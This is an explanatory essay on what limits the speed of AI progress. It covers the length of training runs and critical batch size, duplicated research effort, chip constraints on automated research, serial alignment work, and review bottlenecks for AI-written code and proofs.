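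Training runs have lengthened by about 30% a year over the last decade, according to the same comment, or by about 20% a year since 2010, according to an Epoch AI data page. At 30% a year, the largest runs would take about nine months by the end of the decade. Runs probably can't keep getting longer, because a company that starts later can use better chips and algorithms and may overtake one that started earlier. Epoch AI uses the pace of this progress to estimate the longest run worth doing. In a simple version, where technology improves at a continuous rate g and each run uses the technology available when it starts, the best length is 1/g. If algorithms alone become three times as efficient each year, g is ln 3, or about 1.1, and the best length is about 11 months.

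### Training as a chain of updates

A training run takes weeks because each step depends on the one before it. In each step, or update, processors run the model on a batch of text, calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the model's errors (the gradient), and adjust all the weights slightly. The next update starts from the adjusted weights. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion weights that needed 254,313 updates. At about 0.56 seconds each, the updates took 40 hours on 160 processors.

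Each processor can handle part of the text in a batch, so a larger batch keeps more processors busy. It also makes the gradient more accurate, because each batch is a sample of the training text and a larger sample has less random error. Training can then take fewer, larger steps. But once the gradient is nearly exact, doubling the batch doubles the computation per step and produces almost the same update.

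McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out this trade-off. Suppose that a model trained with batches of B examples needs S updates and E examples in total to reach a given level of performance. Their result is equivalent to

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B) and E = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit).

S_min is the number of updates the model would need even with unlimited batch size, and E_min is the smallest number of examples it could learn from. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min divided by S_min.

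| Batch size | Updates in sequence | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of critical | 11 × S_min | 1.1 × E_min |
| Critical | 2 × S_min | 2 × E_min |
| 10 times critical | 1.1 × S_min | 11 × E_min |
| 100 times critical | 1.01 × S_min | 101 × E_min |

Increasing the batch size from the critical size to 100 times that takes about 50 times as much work and cuts the number of updates by slightly less than half.

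Later research has cast doubt on the exact formula. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) found that the relation between S and E no longer holds under a learning-rate schedule now in use. McCandlish and his co-authors also proposed estimating the critical batch size from the random error in the gradient. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that this estimate was too low by several orders of magnitude for two open OLMo models.

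Merrill and colleagues measured the critical batch size directly. They took a partly trained model, continued its training on 2 billion tokens with several different batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did about as well as the smaller ones. The critical size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. It was similar for models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The researchers then trained the smaller model again, starting with small batches and doubling their size twice. This took 43% fewer sequential updates and gave slightly better results.

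Training on more text requires more sequential updates. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula in which the critical batch size, the largest that is efficient, grows with the number of training tokens to the power 0.47. With 100 times as much text, this batch size is about nine times larger, so the model needs more than 11 times as many updates. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that the best batch size was smaller when text was repeated than in ordinary training, probably because the random error in small batches keeps the model from memorising the repeated text. Developers who run out of new text and repeat what they have may therefore produce a worse model if they use as many processors as possible to meet a deadline.

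### Duplicated effort

Extra researchers also add less than their number suggests, because they partly repeat one another's work. Two factories make twice as many goods as one, but, as Trammell points out, two teams that write the same paper add only one idea. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a standard formula for this, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones:

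new technology per year = L^λ × A^(1 − β).

L is the number of researchers and A is the current level of technology. A λ below 1 means that researchers duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how much harder each further 1% improvement in technology becomes as technology advances.

If research output grows as the number of researchers raised to the power λ, then with λ = 0.5, 10,000 times as many researchers produce 100 times as much, and each contributes a hundredth as much as before. With λ = 0.8 they produce about 1,600 times as much, and with λ = 0.3 only about 16 times. Copies that think 10,000 times as fast would avoid this loss because each could build on its own earlier results, but they would wait just as long for experiments.

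Nobody has a reliable estimate of λ for AI research. In a period of steady growth, only the ratio λ/β can be estimated from historical data. It equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort, which includes both staff and chips, each triple every year, so the ratio is 1. But λ and β could both be 1 or both be 0.5. If the number of researchers suddenly rose 10,000-fold, the pace of progress would at first rise 10,000-fold if λ is 1 and 100-fold if λ is 0.5. The ratio is also uncertain. Estimates of algorithmic progress cited in the paper include 2.5-fold a year for the early stage of training at the largest scale and tenfold a year for the whole process. With the same growth in research effort, the ratios would be about 0.8 and 2.1.

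Trammell objects to the formula itself because it sets no limit on how much adding people can speed up work. If engineers normally take a year to double a factory's productivity, the formula with λ = 0.5 implies that about 2.8 billion times as many engineers could do it in ten minutes. He proposes that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that divides and combines their work, such as software that coordinates teams of agents.

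In Trammell's model, automating research makes progress accelerate without delay only if this technology keeps up with the number of researchers. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, progress accelerates later. If it improves even more slowly, progress may be faster than today but not keep accelerating. Like Aschenbrenner, he expects copies of an AI to be much easier to coordinate than people, at least at first. But copies of one model share its biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr did. He says economists have barely studied the question, and proposes giving ever larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping.

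### Would a shortage of chips hold back AI research?

Most forecasts of automated AI research assume that the number of AI researchers would grow much faster than the number of chips for experiments. AI 2027 forecasts that in March 2027, 200,000 copies of a coding model would only quadruple the pace of algorithmic progress, partly for this reason.

How much this shortage matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the two now contribute equally, and a company gets x times as much thinking but no more chips for experiments. In the usual economic model, an elasticity of 2 multiplies research output by ((1 + √x)/2)², and an elasticity of 0.5 multiplies it by 2/(1 + 1/x). If x is 10,000, output rises about 2,550-fold in the first case and doesn't quite double in the second.

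Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in 2025 from changes in the prices of labour and computing. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, a fixed supply of chips allows fewer experiments as the models grow.

The best evidence that algorithmic improvements depend on scale comes from research by Hans Gundlach and others, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. It found that algorithms had improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. An AI system that tests its ideas on small models could therefore miss many of the improvements that matter most. The authors acknowledge another possible explanation: companies looked mainly for algorithms that work at large scale because they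 expected to have more chips.

However, an algorithm that trains the same model with a third of the computing power also allows three times as many experiments of that size. Better judgement could reduce the number needed. Cunningham and colleagues cite self-reported figures from two AI companies. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI probably would not have made this change unless extra thinking helped even without more experiments, though the share may have started out tiny.

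Cunningham and colleagues calculated what it would take for AI progress to accelerate with no increase in chips or human researchers. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and multiplied three quantities:

λ/β × gain in research effort per point on the index × 6.5 > 1.

The 6.5 figure measures how strongly the index responds to more efficient algorithms. With λ/β = 1, each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. For comparison, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, this is about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point is rising.

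Their conclusion that AI had not yet reached the threshold depends on the value of λ/β. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the ratio is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. If algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 18%. The calculation also gives little indication of how soon each gain would arrive. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay before a more capable system makes research more productive. If every new model doubles research productivity but takes six months to design, train and put to use, productivity rises fourfold in a year. Extra copies of the current model can raise that rate only by shortening the six months or making each new model a larger improvement.

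### Alignment research that needs serial time

The same limits apply to alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares (2022) argued that adding people can't make up for lost time in some of this research. In his example, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 divide into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could do them in five years. The other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 consecutive years. Even if all four run at the same time, alignment takes at least 25 years. If very powerful AI is 26 years away and somebody's research brings it two years closer, alignment comes too late, even if that research also completes all 900 divisible person-years.

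Soares used this to criticise researchers who justify work that makes AI more capable by saying it helps alignment even more. He thought many people could observe the behaviour of existing systems in parallel, whereas a theory of how minds work, or the right concepts for thinking about them, might take many years to mature. In the worst case, a new generation of researchers would have to grow up with a half-finished theory before anyone could complete it. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* quotes his historical examples, including Einstein's general theory of relativity.

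One reader objected that Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, and that engineers can divide their work much more easily, as they do in wartime. Another replied that alignment was not yet a well-defined engineering problem. A further objection was that a practical craft might be good enough for today's systems, which could then help align their successors. Soares invented the person-years in his example and calls it a toy model, so it shows how lost time could matter but not how much serial work alignment needs.

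If the serial part consists mainly of thinking, AI could shorten it. A system that reasons 30 times as fast as a person could do 25 years of theoretical work in ten months. A million copies running at human speed, however, might not finish sooner than a few good ones. The extra speed would help only if people could trust the system's conclusions, which is part of what alignment research is trying to achieve.

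### Delays move to review and release

When AI speeds up one stage of a project, work can pile up at the next. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who began using AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the average change after a developer adopted all three kinds of tool studied, from automatic completion to agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a request for other people to review changes before they join the main program.

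| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the shrinkage to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and this human effort. In the equal-shares model above, an unlimited supply of code would then raise output by only 26%. They also found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after launch.

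The figures may overstate the bottleneck, since a release can contain more improvements than before, and lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. The low usage could also mean that the extra apps were bad or that customers had not yet found them. The study's data could not show which explanation was right, and they excluded most software that companies write for their own use.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average active developer went from writing about 21 pull requests a month to 44. The company's total rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review.

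The company dealt with this mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also looked less closely, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Even so, engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that such measures miss undetected faults and code that will be hard to maintain.

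Evidence from other projects is mixed on how much human review AI-written code receives. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI developers and found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often, with a typical gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than code written by people.

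Mathematicians face a similar backlog of AI-written proofs, including Claude's proof that VP ≠ VNP and many of OpenAI's October manuscripts. For the Navier–Stokes proof, the Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year waiting period is far longer than the 88 hours the agents took to find it. An investor writing in The Business Times describes the same problem at curl, a small program inside many devices. Its maintainers stopped paying for reports of security flaws after receiving many poor ones written by AI. The reports are now mostly accurate, but there are still too many, and each real flaw needs fixing.

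### Can AI shorten the slow stages too?

People who expect rapid progress reply that AI will speed up experiments and checking too. Simulation can replace some physical tests, and many simulations can run at once. Trammell gives the example of an accurate production-line simulator, which would let engineers test many changes in parallel. In April 2025, the FDA announced a plan to replace some animal tests of antibody drugs with computer models and laboratory-grown human tissue. This could save months or years per drug, but researchers first need evidence that the models predict what happens in people, and some of that evidence has to come from trials.

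Automated laboratories can run day and night and choose each experiment as soon as they have the previous result. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists disputed whether the materials were really new and whether the system had identified them correctly, so the automated analysis needed checking. Robots shorten only the gaps between experiments, because each sample still has to spend hours in a furnace.

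Machine verification has the strongest evidence so far. NDTV reports that in September 2026 Claude translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, working largely on its own. The translation has 13 million lines and 30,300 theorems. A project led by people at Imperial College London began in 2024 with five years of funding, and aimed in that time only to reduce the theorem to results known by the end of the 1980s.

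If Lean and the computer running it work correctly, nobody has to read the 13 million lines to trust Claude's version. A mathematician only has to confirm that the final statement is Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes a few minutes because it fits on one line. The statement that VP ≠ VNP takes longer to check because it relies on formal definitions of circuits, polynomials and the two classes.
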